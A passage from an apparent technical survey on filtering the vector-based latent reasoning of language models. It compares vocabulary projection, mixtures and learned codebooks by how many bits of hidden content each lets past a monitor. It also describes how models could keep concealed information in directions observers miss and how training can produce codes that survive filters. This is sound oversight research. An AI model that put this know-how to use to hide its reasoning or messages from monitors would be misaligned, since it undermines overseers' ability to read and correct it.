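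Tarasov and colleagues found that the headline figure of 1,568 tokens needs correcting. Kuratov and colleagues had scored each prediction after showing the model the correct text up to that point. On this test, Tarasov and colleagues measured 99.96% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. When the model had to write the passage on its own, average accuracy fell to about 40%, because the few errors tended to come at the beginning and disrupt everything after them. They still stored 1,438 tokens on average when they added one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each stage.

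They also showed that a vector's capacity depends on the network that reads it. They cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it to repair the damage. With one layer it could recover 119 tokens from a vector, with eight layers 625, and with all 36 layers 774. A small monitoring model could therefore miss content that a larger one can extract.

A vector can also store text without enabling the model to reason with it. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector in front of a question and kept the question's full text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 61.9% to about 41%. On another test, where the model had to write its answers, accuracy dropped to nearly zero, whereas a random vector did little harm. The stored vectors seem to force the model to recite the text they encode.

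These figures are closer to a ceiling than to what a latent state normally holds, because the search for one vector could take up to 5,000 steps, while a model in the middle of reasoning gets a single pass. According to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders that work without such a search typically fit no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss, which is at most 170 bits. If reworded text can hide at most about 3 bits per kilobyte, a vector with 170 bits to spare could still hide more information than 50 kilobytes of reworded text.

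### Directions the next step ignores

Part of a vector can change without affecting the network that reads it. Suppose the next step begins by multiplying the latent state $h$ by a matrix $A$, and let $n$ be a vector for which $An = 0$. Then

$$
A(h + n) = Ah
$$

and the next step can't tell whether $n$ is there. As a toy example, take a latent state of two numbers, (3, 0.7), and a next step that uses only the first. The 3 is the number of times John cuts the grass in a year. The 0.7 could be anything, and the calculation would come out the same. But a different reader that looks at the second number would receive it intact.

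Directions that the model's next step ignores are the closest thing a vector has to a free choice of wording. A paraphraser would replace the vector's value along such a direction with a random number, and a canonicalizer would set it to zero. Neither change would reduce accuracy, and either would prevent the model from using that direction to pass information to other readers, such as a second model that receives a copy of the vector. But neither would remove content that the model hides from observers and uses in its own next step, since that content has to lie in directions the next step reads.

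It is also hard to establish that a real network ignores a direction. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, ranked the directions in the internal vectors of Llama 2 models by how strongly they affect the scores for the next token. The bottom 5% barely affect those scores, so an observer who translates vectors into likely words would hardly notice anything stored there. In the 13-billion-parameter model, these are 256 of 5,120 directions, yet some layers write to them and others read from them. When an attention head has no useful token to attend to, these directions help the model direct the head's attention to the first token, where it does little harm.

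When Cancedda removed these directions after an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse and its text degenerated into repetition. When he kept them and removed a different quarter of the directions after a middle layer, the average prediction error rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. A filter that discards whatever has no visible connection to words may therefore break the model.

Experiments that change part of a vector and watch the output can mislead in the opposite way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a change can activate a dormant pathway through directions that normally have no effect on the output. A change in the output therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses the changed directions, and random content in an apparently unused direction may not be harmless.

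### Training with the filter in place

Developers normally add a text paraphraser after training. With latent reasoning, they may want the filter in place during training, because a model that has never worked from filtered vectors is likely to lose accuracy when it first receives them. This creates a risk that is much weaker for text. If the filter $f$ is smooth, the training signal that shapes Coconut's latent states still gets through it:

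$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(h)} \cdot \frac{\partial f(h)}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}
$$

Here $L$ is the training error, and $\theta$ denotes the weights that produced the latent state. The middle term is zero in any direction that the filter flattens, so the model receives a training signal only in the directions that pass through. Training thus pushes the model to encode the information it needs in those directions. If that information includes content an observer can't read, training will gradually produce a form of it that survives the filter. Rewording text breaks this chain of derivatives, so a model can adapt to a text paraphraser only by trial and error.

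Work on images provides some evidence. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied a pair of networks that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Training penalized any difference between the original and rebuilt photographs. Maps leave out details such as roof texture, so perfect reconstruction should have been impossible. Yet the rebuilt photographs showed the black dots on a roof that was plain gray on the map. Although the networks weren't designed to do this, the first had hidden the details in the map as faint, rapidly varying noise, and the second had learned to read it. The code was fragile because this training included no filter. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

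*HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) shows that networks can learn to hide information that survives a filter if they train with the filter in place. The team trained one network to hide 30 bits in an image and another to recover them. When the networks had trained without compression, JPEG reduced accuracy to 50% of bits, which is chance. JPEG compression isn't smooth, so the team trained other networks with a smooth imitation of it, and these recovered 85% of bits after real JPEG compression. If the errors are independent, about 12 bits of information out of the original 30 got through. These networks also distorted the image more. Varying the filter offered little protection against hidden information, since networks trained on a mixture of distortions did almost as well in most cases as networks trained on a single type.

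A third experiment points the other way. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) added faint noise to the image passed between the two CycleGAN networks throughout training. To measure hidden content, they replaced every color in this intermediate image with the nearest one that belonged there and recorded how much the reconstruction error increased. The noise reduced this increase from 27.4 to 9.2 on video-game street scenes and from 21.8 to 12.3 on maps, and the translations improved slightly. However, this measure would miss a code that used only colors that belonged in the image.

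The results probably differ because training rewarded different things. Zhu and colleagues rewarded recovery of the message, which pushed their networks toward a more robust code. In CycleGAN, the hidden signal was one of several ways to reduce the error, and noise made it less effective. Latent reasoning resembles both cases, because training rewards only the answer, but the model can't reach the answer without passing intermediate results through the filter.

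The main counter-argument comes from text models. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that these models generally have much more difficulty learning to compute in concealed form than learning to pass on a concealed message. This is less reassuring for vectors, because a latent state, unlike a text model's hidden calculation, doesn't have to look like an innocent answer.

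### Four measures for comparing filters

Bits remaining is the capacity of a reasoning step after the filter. If the filter can output only $K$ different vectors, this is at most $\log_2 K$ bits per latent state. Otherwise, it has to be measured with an experiment like the one Roger and Greenblatt ran on text. It includes both useful and hidden content, so it is an upper limit on how much the model can hide. If the filter was present during training, only a measurement on the finished model is valid.

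Accuracy lost is how many percentage points accuracy drops when the filter is applied, measured on problems that need the latent states. Deleting Coconut's latent states lowers its accuracy on GSM8K by 28 points, so a filter that lowers it by nearly as much has removed almost everything useful in them.

Compute added is the extra time or number of passes through the network that a filter requires. On GSM8K, Coconut is 0.17 seconds faster per problem than written reasoning, so a filter that adds more than that makes latent reasoning the slower of the two.

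Legibility is how well an observer can tell what a filtered state contributes to the reasoning, for example by naming the intermediate result it carries. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) lists ways to turn latent states back into text, such as scoring them against the vocabulary or training a decoder to write out the corresponding reasoning step. A filtered state can carry few bits and still be illegible. If a filter rounds every latent state to one of 1,000 vectors, each filtered state carries at most 10 bits, but an observer who sees vector 417 can't interpret it until someone works out what the model uses it for.

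## Projecting a latent state onto the vocabulary

Coconut skips the step that turns a text model's last hidden state into a word, and the most obvious filter restores it. The filter scores the latent state against every token in the vocabulary and builds the next input from the embeddings of the best matches. The model then continues from tokens that a person can look up. How much information the filter removes depends on how many tokens it keeps and whether it keeps their weights.

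### One token, every token, or the top few

The strictest version keeps only the best match. As before, $W$ is the matrix that scores tokens and $e(v)$ is the embedding of token $v$:

$$
v^* = \arg\max_v \,(W h_t)_v, \qquad f_{\text{one}}(h_t) = e(v^*)
$$

A text model that always picks the most likely token decodes its state to that token, then embeds the token as its next input. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table to score tokens and to embed them. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that in such models, decoding and re-embedding a state moves it to the nearest token embedding. This is exact only if all embeddings have the same length, since the scores favor longer ones. Coconut passes on $h_t$ itself, so on this view it approximates ordinary text generation only when $h_t$ is already close to a token embedding.

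*Soft Thinking* (2025) keeps the whole probability distribution instead. It averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

$$
p = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_t / \tau), \qquad f_{\text{all}}(h_t) = \sum_v p_v \, e(v)
$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight spreads. A low temperature brings the mixture close to the best match, and a very high temperature pushes every state toward the same average. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) uses the same formula to keep latent states tied to the token embedding space.

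Soft Thinking lets ordinary text models reason in vectors without extra training. Its formula, a weighted average of embeddings, can also filter any latent state before it becomes the next input. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to this kind of reasoning, suggests that models can process these averages without extra training because the averages stay near inputs the model was trained on. A weighted average always lies within the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the region between them.

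A compromise is to keep the $k$ likeliest tokens, $S_k$, and rescale their weights to add up to 1:

$$
f_k(h_t) = \frac{\sum_{v \in S_k} p_v \, e(v)}{\sum_{v \in S_k} p_v}
$$

*ThinkRouter* (2026), a method that alternates between mixtures and ordinary tokens, builds its mixtures this way.

In the lawn-mowing problem, the latent state for the step that divides 12 by 4 might give "3" a probability of 0.60, "4" 0.30, "12" 0.06, and all other tokens a total of 0.04. Keeping only the best match passes on the embedding of "3" and loses the probabilities of the alternatives. Keeping the top two passes on two-thirds of the embedding of "3" plus one-third of the embedding of "4". The full mixture also includes a small amount of every other token's embedding.

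### How many bits get through

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the best match carries at most about 17 bits, as any written token does. For the top ten, the number of possible sets gives

$$
\log_2 \binom{100{,}000}{10} \approx 144 \text{ bits}
$$

This is the capacity of ten written tokens, 166 bits, minus the 22 bits that their order could carry. The weights sum to 1, so nine of the ten can vary freely. If the next step can distinguish 16 levels in each, the weights add at most 36 bits.

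| Tokens kept | Bits for which tokens | Bits for their weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 10 | 144 | up to 36 at 16 levels each |
| 30 | 391 | up to 116 at 16 levels each |
| All | 0 | no useful upper limit |

These figures are upper bounds, since a real latent state may not be able to select every possible set of ten tokens. But encoders that compress text in a single pass typically fit at most about 170 bits into a vector. A top-ten filter therefore guarantees little, because it could let through about as much information as a model can write in one pass.

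The full mixture guarantees even less. When a model uses the same table for scoring and embedding, a small change in the latent state changes the mixture by

$$
\frac{\partial f_{\text{all}}}{\partial h_t} = \frac{1}{\tau}\, \operatorname{Cov}_p(e)
$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}_p(e)$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which measures how widely they spread in each direction under the probabilities $p$. Every token has some probability, however small, so the spread is above zero in every direction unless all the embeddings happen to lie in a flat slice of the space. It follows that two different latent states always produce two different mixtures. In exact arithmetic, the full mixture removes nothing.

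In practice the mixture shrinks differences, sometimes below what the computer can represent. If one token has a probability of 99.9%, all the others together shift the mixture by roughly a thousandth of the distance between embeddings. A common 16-bit number format keeps only two or three significant digits, so it rounds most of that shift away. When a model is confident, the full mixture is therefore nearly the same as the embedding of its most likely token. But the mixture is smooth, unlike the choice of a single token, so a model trained with it could learn to spread its probabilities and keep more room for hidden content.

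The shrinking may also remove content that the model needs. *Beyond Tokens* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that latent states usually lie outside the convex hull of the token embeddings, so no mixture of those embeddings can equal them. Its method, DyLaR, computes the remainder that the mixture misses, $h_t - f_{\text{all}}(h_t)$, projects it onto the vocabulary too, and adds part of the result back. On four question-answering tests, average accuracy with Llama 3.1-8B was 50.3% for written reasoning, 50.7% for Soft Thinking and 54.1% for DyLaR. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 48.2%, 49.1% and 53.2%. Some of DyLaR's gain may come from its other feature, switching to ordinary tokens when the model is confident. But if the remainder improves answers, it contains something that the model can use and that a list of likely words doesn't show.

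Only the single-token version limits a latent state about as tightly as text. Even then, six latent states in GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,000, could carry up to 94 bits. The filter restores the sampling that Coconut removed but doesn't paraphrase anything. An overseer could also merge tokens that mean the same thing, such as "3", "three" and "Three". If every token belonged to a group of four equivalents, merging each group would remove 2 of the 17 bits.

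### Reading trained models through the vocabulary

Projection can preserve the reasoning only if the latent states already resemble tokens. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each with six latent states. The tasks were arithmetic problems from an expanded version of GSM8K and logic puzzles from ProntoQA and ProsQA.

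Like Aswal and colleagues, they found that the models need their latent states for arithmetic but not for the logic puzzles. They replaced each state with the average for its position, which erases everything specific to the problem. On GPT-2, arithmetic accuracy fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. On Llama, it fell by 25.0 points for CODI but only 5.8 for Coconut. Accuracy on the puzzles never changed by more than 0.2 points, so they decoded only the arithmetic states.

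A program took the ten best-matching tokens for each latent state and searched these lists for a complete reference solution. The numbers used in a step had to appear before its result. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. The best matches for Coconut's six latent states were, in order, an answer marker, "30", an end-of-text marker, the answer marker, "40", and the answer marker again. The numbers 3 and 10 ranked second and third for the first state, as did 5 and 8 for the fourth.

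In Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the reference solution for 54% of the problems that the model answered correctly. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the search could also take numbers directly from the question. For the other three models, the rate was 65% to 71% with the question's numbers but only 8% to 17% without them, because these models mostly store results and not the numbers that go into them. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to unrelated problems. Even the best of five was found only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists aren't long enough to contain just any calculation. Longer solutions were harder to find, with the rate for Coconut on GPT-2 falling from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

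They also developed a method that needs no reference solution. It takes a calculation that could have produced the top number in a state, changes one of the numbers in the question, and checks whether the top number changes accordingly. In one problem, a state's top number was 17, which could have come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The first calculation passed all three checks and the second passed only one. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a full solution in which every step passed at least one check for 93% of correctly answered problems, and one in which every step passed all three for 67%.

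These results are encouraging for a readout, but they don't show that a filter would work. In Carmen's problem, the single-token filter would keep 30 and 40 and drop the 3, 10, 5 and 8. The model might recover those four numbers from the question, or it might depend on the copies in its latent states. A top-ten filter would keep them. In three of the four models, the ten best matches hold at least 90% of the probability in a typical problem, but CODI on Llama needs about 5,000 tokens to reach the same share. Four of the six best matches in Carmen's problem are markers from which an observer learns nothing about the arithmetic. A model could use its choice of marker as a code, and the single-token filter would let that code through.

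Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection misses concepts that take more than one token, as well as directions in the latent space that don't line up with the vocabulary. In one problem, 30% seems to appear as "30". In another, the missing intermediate result was 21, but the lists contained "210" and "2100", which may stand for it. Signs such as plus and minus rarely appear. They also caution that the models may be readable only because they learned from written solutions, and that finding a solution in the states doesn't prove that the model uses it. The control model of Aswal and colleagues supports the point about use.

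Chang and colleagues found a weaker match between latent states and words in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the latent states that corresponded to each written step and scored the average against the vocabulary. The top token agreed with the written step 38% of the time, well above chance. A linear map raised the cosine similarity between the latent states and the model's internal vectors for the same written steps by 0.61. The latent states may therefore contain a good deal of information about a step that the top token does not express.

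### Vectors against words

Comparing Coconut with written reasoning gives a rough estimate of how committing to words affects accuracy. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut scored 97.0% on the ProsQA puzzles, against 77.5% for written reasoning, and 34.1% on GSM8K arithmetic, against 42.9%. Taken at face value, committing to words would lower accuracy by 19.5 points on ProsQA and raise it by 8.8 on GSM8K.

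Neither number measures the effect of a filter, because they come from separately trained models and the written version also takes about three times as many steps. The ProsQA advantage doesn't depend on vectors. Hao and colleagues trained one variant on the same schedule without latent states, which scored 95.5%, and another with fixed "pause" tokens in their place, which scored 96.6%. On GSM8K, where the latent states matter, these variants reached only 21.6% and 24.1%.

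Dilgren and Wiegreffe made a fairer comparison by training single models that can answer directly, reason in words or reason in vectors, depending on a control token. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, words | GSM8K, vectors | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, words | ProsQA, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 94.2 |
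| Coconut, Llama | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 |

On ProsQA, reasoning in vectors scores at most 7.4 points higher than reasoning in words, and no higher than answering directly. On arithmetic, reasoning in words scores 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than reasoning in vectors. This gap depends on the training run. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite an earlier CODI model on Llama for which it was only half a point.

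Newer methods have narrowed the gap between latent and written reasoning on arithmetic. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's vectors for the written solution to guide each latent state during training. On GPT-2, this method scored 44.4%, against 42.5% for written reasoning. It scored lower than written reasoning on Llama-3.2-1B (56.6% against 63.0%) and on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model (46.7% against 59.8%). Reasoning in words instead of vectors would therefore lose little accuracy on these problems.

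The extra computation is also modest. In GPT-2, the scoring table has about 39 million entries and the 12 layers have about 85 million weights, so scoring the vocabulary adds almost half to the work of a latent step. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it adds less than a tenth. The full mixture needs a second pass over the table, while a top-ten mixture needs almost no further work. Written reasoning already scores the vocabulary at every token, so Coconut with a filter would still be faster because it takes fewer steps. Lv and colleagues found that DyLaR, which projects more than once per step, was on average about 5% slower than written reasoning. To save computation, *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scoring step during reasoning with a small network that produces the next input directly. Adding a vocabulary filter would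 undo that saving.

### Snapping latent states to tokens

A direct test takes one trained model, replaces its latent states with tokens while it reasons, and measures the loss. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, ran such a test on agents that alternate between writing text and reasoning in vectors. A small network turns each hidden state into the next input, and training pulls that input toward the embedding of the token that the written solution had in the same place. Zou and colleagues then tried several replacements on MATH500, a set of competition math problems:

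| Change to the latent states | Accuracy, 8B model | Accuracy, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Nearest token embedding | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Average latent state | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Latent states from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Embedding of a random token | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| No latent mode, text only | 80.4% | 78.8% |

The lower rows show that these models depend on what their latent states contain. Snapping each state to the nearest token preserves nearly all of that content. It lowers scores by one or two points, which is less than the average variation of about 3 points between runs on math tests. The models also scored higher with snapped states than when confined to text, although confinement may have hurt them because they had trained to use both modes.

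This is the best evidence that the strictest projection can do little harm, but it comes from models built to limit that harm. On average, snapping moved a latent state by only a fifth of its length. Coconut's training doesn't hold its states so close to tokens, so the same filter would probably hurt it more. The result is more useful to a developer willing to train a model this way, because a latent state that stays near a token is easier to read and loses little when the filter removes the rest.

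However, the filter can still let information through in the length of a vector. Zou and colleagues rescaled each token embedding to the length of the vector it replaced, so a model that learned to encode information in that length could send several extra bits per state. Giving every replacement its standard length would prevent this, though it might reduce accuracy.

Chang and colleagues tried something gentler with Coconut and CODI models. They moved each latent state part of the way toward its full mixture:

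$$
h_t' = (1-\alpha)\, h_t + \alpha\, f_{\text{all}}(h_t)
$$

Accuracy on three sets of math problems rose by 0.4 to 1.2 points in every combination of model and method. Moving a state toward the vocabulary may correct small errors in it. The experiment is a weak test of a filter, because the original state is still present with weight $1-\alpha$. In another experiment, removing all the latent states changed only 10.7% of the answers, so the models may not have depended on them much.

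### Whether a mixture is more than its top token

Dropping the other tokens in a mixture loses almost nothing if they barely affect the next step. *Soft Thinking* argues that they do matter, because a mixture lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once, and reports higher accuracy and shorter reasoning on math and programming problems.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, disagree. They ran QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, on competition math and examined nearly a million reasoning steps. At each step they compared the model's next prediction after the mixture with its predictions after the top token alone and the second token alone. The mixture and the top token usually gave almost identical predictions, while the second token's prediction often differed from the mixture's by as much as the measure allows.

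To see where the second token's influence disappears, they mixed two tokens with different meanings, 60% of one and 40% of the other, and decoded the model's internal vectors layer by layer. Both tokens left traces in the first two or three layers. After that, the 40% token's traces faded and the 60% token dominated. So the model receives the extra information but largely discards it before making its prediction.

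Their accuracy results allow a comparison of projection rules in the same model. Always choosing the likeliest token is the single-token filter, and their version of Soft Thinking keeps at most the top 30 tokens. These are the averages they report over eight tests of math, science and programming:

| Model | Likeliest token | Mixture of top tokens | Randomly sampled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 72.1% | 78.5% |
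| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 80.1% | 82.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 79.2% | 83.0% |

The mixture does slightly better than the most likely token in two models and worse in the third. Sampling does better than the mixture in all three. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the top token dominates each prediction, so the model keeps to its most confident path and tends toward generic, repetitive reasoning. Zou and colleagues also found that Soft Thinking scored lower than written reasoning on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, with 14.6% against 20.4% for models with 8 billion parameters and 15.5% against 19.4% for those with 14 billion.

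Mixtures improve when they include some chance. Wu and colleagues draw a random number $g_v$ for each token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and use these weights in place of the original probabilities:

$$
y_v = \frac{\exp\big((g_v + \log p_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((g_u + \log p_u)/\tau\big)}
$$

The token with the largest weight is then a random draw from $p$, as in ordinary sampling, but the other tokens keep some weight. With $\tau = 0.5$, the reported averages were 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than with sampled tokens. These models would lose about that much if a filter reduced each randomized mixture to one sampled token, but the filter would cut the capacity of a step from hundreds of bits to about 17.

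For off-the-shelf models, projecting a mixture onto one token loses little accuracy, mainly because the mixture added so little. Training could change this. Wu and colleagues think that models follow a single line of reasoning because of the transformer's design and its training to predict one next token, and they suggest training models to predict several tokens at once. A model that used the lower-ranked tokens more would lose more accuracy under a single-token filter, and its mixtures could carry more hidden content if the overseer did not use the filter.

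## Rounding latent states to a learned codebook

A developer can train the list of vectors that latent states are rounded to, instead of using the fixed list of word vectors in the model's vocabulary. In vector quantization, a filter replaces each latent state with the nearest of $K$ stored vectors, and training adjusts both the states and the stored vectors to fit each other. The stored vectors are the entries of a codebook, and an entry's number is its code. This comes closer to canonicalization than any other filter for latent states, because all the states nearest to an entry are replaced by that entry, which removes the differences between them.

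### How the rounding works

Call the entries $c_1, \dots, c_K$. The filter finds the closest one and passes it on:

$$
k^* = \arg\min_{k} \|h - c_k\|^2, \qquad f(h) = c_{k^*}
$$

In the earlier toy latent state (3, 0.7), the calculation needs only the 3. If the codebook contains (3, 0) and (4, 0), the squared distances to them are 0.49 and 1.49, so the filter outputs (3, 0). It also maps (3.2, −0.4) to (3, 0), which corrects the 3.2 to 3. In both cases, it removes whatever the second number encoded. But if a state drifts to (3.51, 0), the filter outputs (4, 0), and the rest of the calculation goes wrong.

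The standard way to learn a codebook is the vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes its parts: an encoder that turns the input into vectors, a step that swaps each vector for its nearest entry, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the entries. Training minimizes

$$
L = L_{\text{rebuild}} + \big\|\operatorname{sg}[h] - c_{k^*}\big\|^2 + \beta\, \big\|h - \operatorname{sg}[c_{k^*}]\big\|^2
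$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ ("stop gradient") tells the training procedure to treat a quantity as a constant. The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the input. The second pulls the chosen entry toward the state, and the third pulls the state toward the entry, with a strength set by $\beta$.

Rounding creates a difficulty for training. A small change in $h$ nearly always leaves the chosen entry the same, so the slope of $f$ is zero almost everywhere and the encoder would learn nothing from the decoder's errors. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, computes

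$$
f_{\text{st}}(h) = h + \operatorname{sg}[c_{k^*} - h]
$$

The rounded value is exactly $c_{k^*}$, but its slope with respect to $h$ is 1, so the training signal passes through as if no rounding had happened. A model can therefore learn to choose whichever codes help its later steps, including codes that no observer understands. Unlike a smooth filter, though, the codebook limits the model to $K$ possible messages per step, and training can't raise that limit.

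Distance is a poor guide to whether two latent states mean the same thing, so rounding to the nearest codebook entry has the same weakness. Training partly fixes this, because the decoder fails if the encoder puts states with different roles in the same cell. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of training to study a frozen language model, fitting a codebook to its hidden states with the aim that tokens of similar meaning share a code. But the loss doesn't prevent two distant entries from meaning the same thing. When they do, the model can use either one, and which one it uses can carry hidden content.

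### Entries that nobody uses

Codebooks often collapse, meaning that the model ends up using only a few entries. This happens because the loss moves an entry only when some state selects it, so an entry that starts far from all the states never moves closer and stays unused.

Developers have several defenses against this. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the initial entries by clustering real data, so each starts near some states. It also adds random noise to a state before looking for its nearest entry, so neighboring entries can also be selected. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) passes all the entries through a small shared network, so an update meant for one entry moves the others too.

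Collapse partly helps an overseer, because a model that uses only 64 of 1,024 entries sends at most 6 bits per step instead of 10. The unused entries are still a risk, since further training could turn a rare code into a signal. Deleting entries that the model never selects lowers the maximum number of bits per step and shouldn't affect accuracy.

### Sixty bits in six steps

A codebook of 1,024 entries limits each latent state to $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits, or 60 bits for the six latent states of a typical Coconut model. Replacing each state with its best-matching word from GPT-2's vocabulary would allow up to 94 bits across the six states. Letting the model choose how many of the six states to use adds less than a hundredth of a bit.

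The 60 bits include everything the model needs for the problem. If each state has to convey a whole number between 0 and 1,023, the arithmetic uses all 10 bits. If only 256 different results ever occur and the codebook has four synonyms for each, 2 bits per state are free to carry other information. Codebook size is therefore the most important setting, and the best choice is the smallest codebook that doesn't reduce accuracy.

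Chang, Liu and colleagues tested codebook sizes from 2,500 to 40,000 entries. Accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems rose up to 10,000 entries and then leveled off, with an occasional slight decline. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 entries would add 2 bits per state without improving accuracy, so a developer concerned about hidden content has good reason to stop at 10,000.

### A language without a dictionary

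Limiting the number of messages does not make any of them readable. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in 64 invented tokens with names like "F" and "BB". As with rounding, the result is a short sequence of entries from a learned list, but the model picks each token directly, without an encoder. The tokens start with random embeddings. In the first phase of training, the model can use the written solution while it processes the invented tokens, but must then answer from the question and those tokens alone. Later it learns to produce the tokens without a written solution, and reinforcement learning rewards the sequences that lead to good responses.

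On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% this way, against 92.6% with written reasoning and the same kind of reinforcement learning. It generated an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the response, compared with 1,671 for written reasoning. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the invented tokens before the model answered, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, so the order of the tokens matters. The original model scores about the same as the shuffled version without any of this training. The most common invented tokens appear far more often than the rest, in a pattern resembling word frequencies in human languages.

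An overseer can see every token this model uses but doesn't know what any of them mean, because no part of the system translates them. A sequence can contain up to 128 tokens of 6 bits each, or 768 bits. Ramji and colleagues suggest that monitors could analyze these sequences. This is reasonable, because 64 symbols are far easier to study than a space of vectors. An overseer could delete or swap a token and watch how the response changes. But someone would have to repeat this work for each new model, and a token may mean different things in different sequences.

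Information can also bypass the codes in this method. In the first round of training, Ramji and colleagues choose the invented tokens at random, so they carry no information about the solution. Anything the answer gains from the written solution must come through the vectors stored at the tokens' positions in the key-value cache. Once the written solution is removed, those vectors depend only on the question and the tokens, but they can still hold intermediate results that the tokens don't encode.

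### Codes in place of the first written steps

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a VQ-VAE to shorten written reasoning. The encoder turns each chunk of 16 text tokens into one vector, and the VQ-VAE rounds that vector to one of 1,024 codebook entries. The resulting code carries at most 10 bits and replaces 16 tokens that could carry up to 266, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000. The decoder also receives the question when it rebuilds the text, so the code doesn't have to repeat information from the question.

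The team then adds the 1,024 codes to the vocabulary of an ordinary language model and fine-tunes it on solutions that begin in codes and continue in words. The length of the coded part varies randomly across examples, up to 16 codes, which replace 256 text tokens. At test time, the model predicts codes the same way it predicts words, so nothing has to be rounded. The same limit applies because the next step still receives only the chosen code.

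On ProntoQA, the mixed model scored 100% with an average of 7.7 tokens, against 98.8% and 92.5 tokens for written reasoning. In a maze where an agent has to collect keys to open colored doors, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of cases, against 43% for written reasoning, with less than a third of the tokens. The math results are more informative. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent:

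| Model | Answer only | Written reasoning | Codes, then words | Codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.8 | 42.7 | 48.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.1 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 | 80.1 | 84.1 | 19.9 |

Replacing the opening of the written reasoning with codes raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but replacing all of it removed nearly all the benefit of reasoning, and the smallest model did worse than with no reasoning at all. Introducing the codes gradually during training helped only a little, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 23.1%. Su and colleagues think the words left when only the opening is replaced help the model interpret the codes.

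The solution lengths suggest that the models still do nearly all their reasoning in words. On GSM8K, the largest model's average solution shrank from 209.5 tokens to 193.9. Replacing 16 text tokens with one code saves 15 tokens, so if the rest of the solution stays the same length, the average solution contains about one code. Across seven math tests and three models, the average saving was 17%. These results show that a model can tolerate some coded reasoning, but they are weak evidence that it can reason in codes.

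Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns, but say that the VQ-VAE's decoder can turn them back into text. However, a 10-bit code can distinguish only 1,024 continuations of a given question, so most of a decoded 16-token passage must be guesswork.

### Codes with a decoder attached

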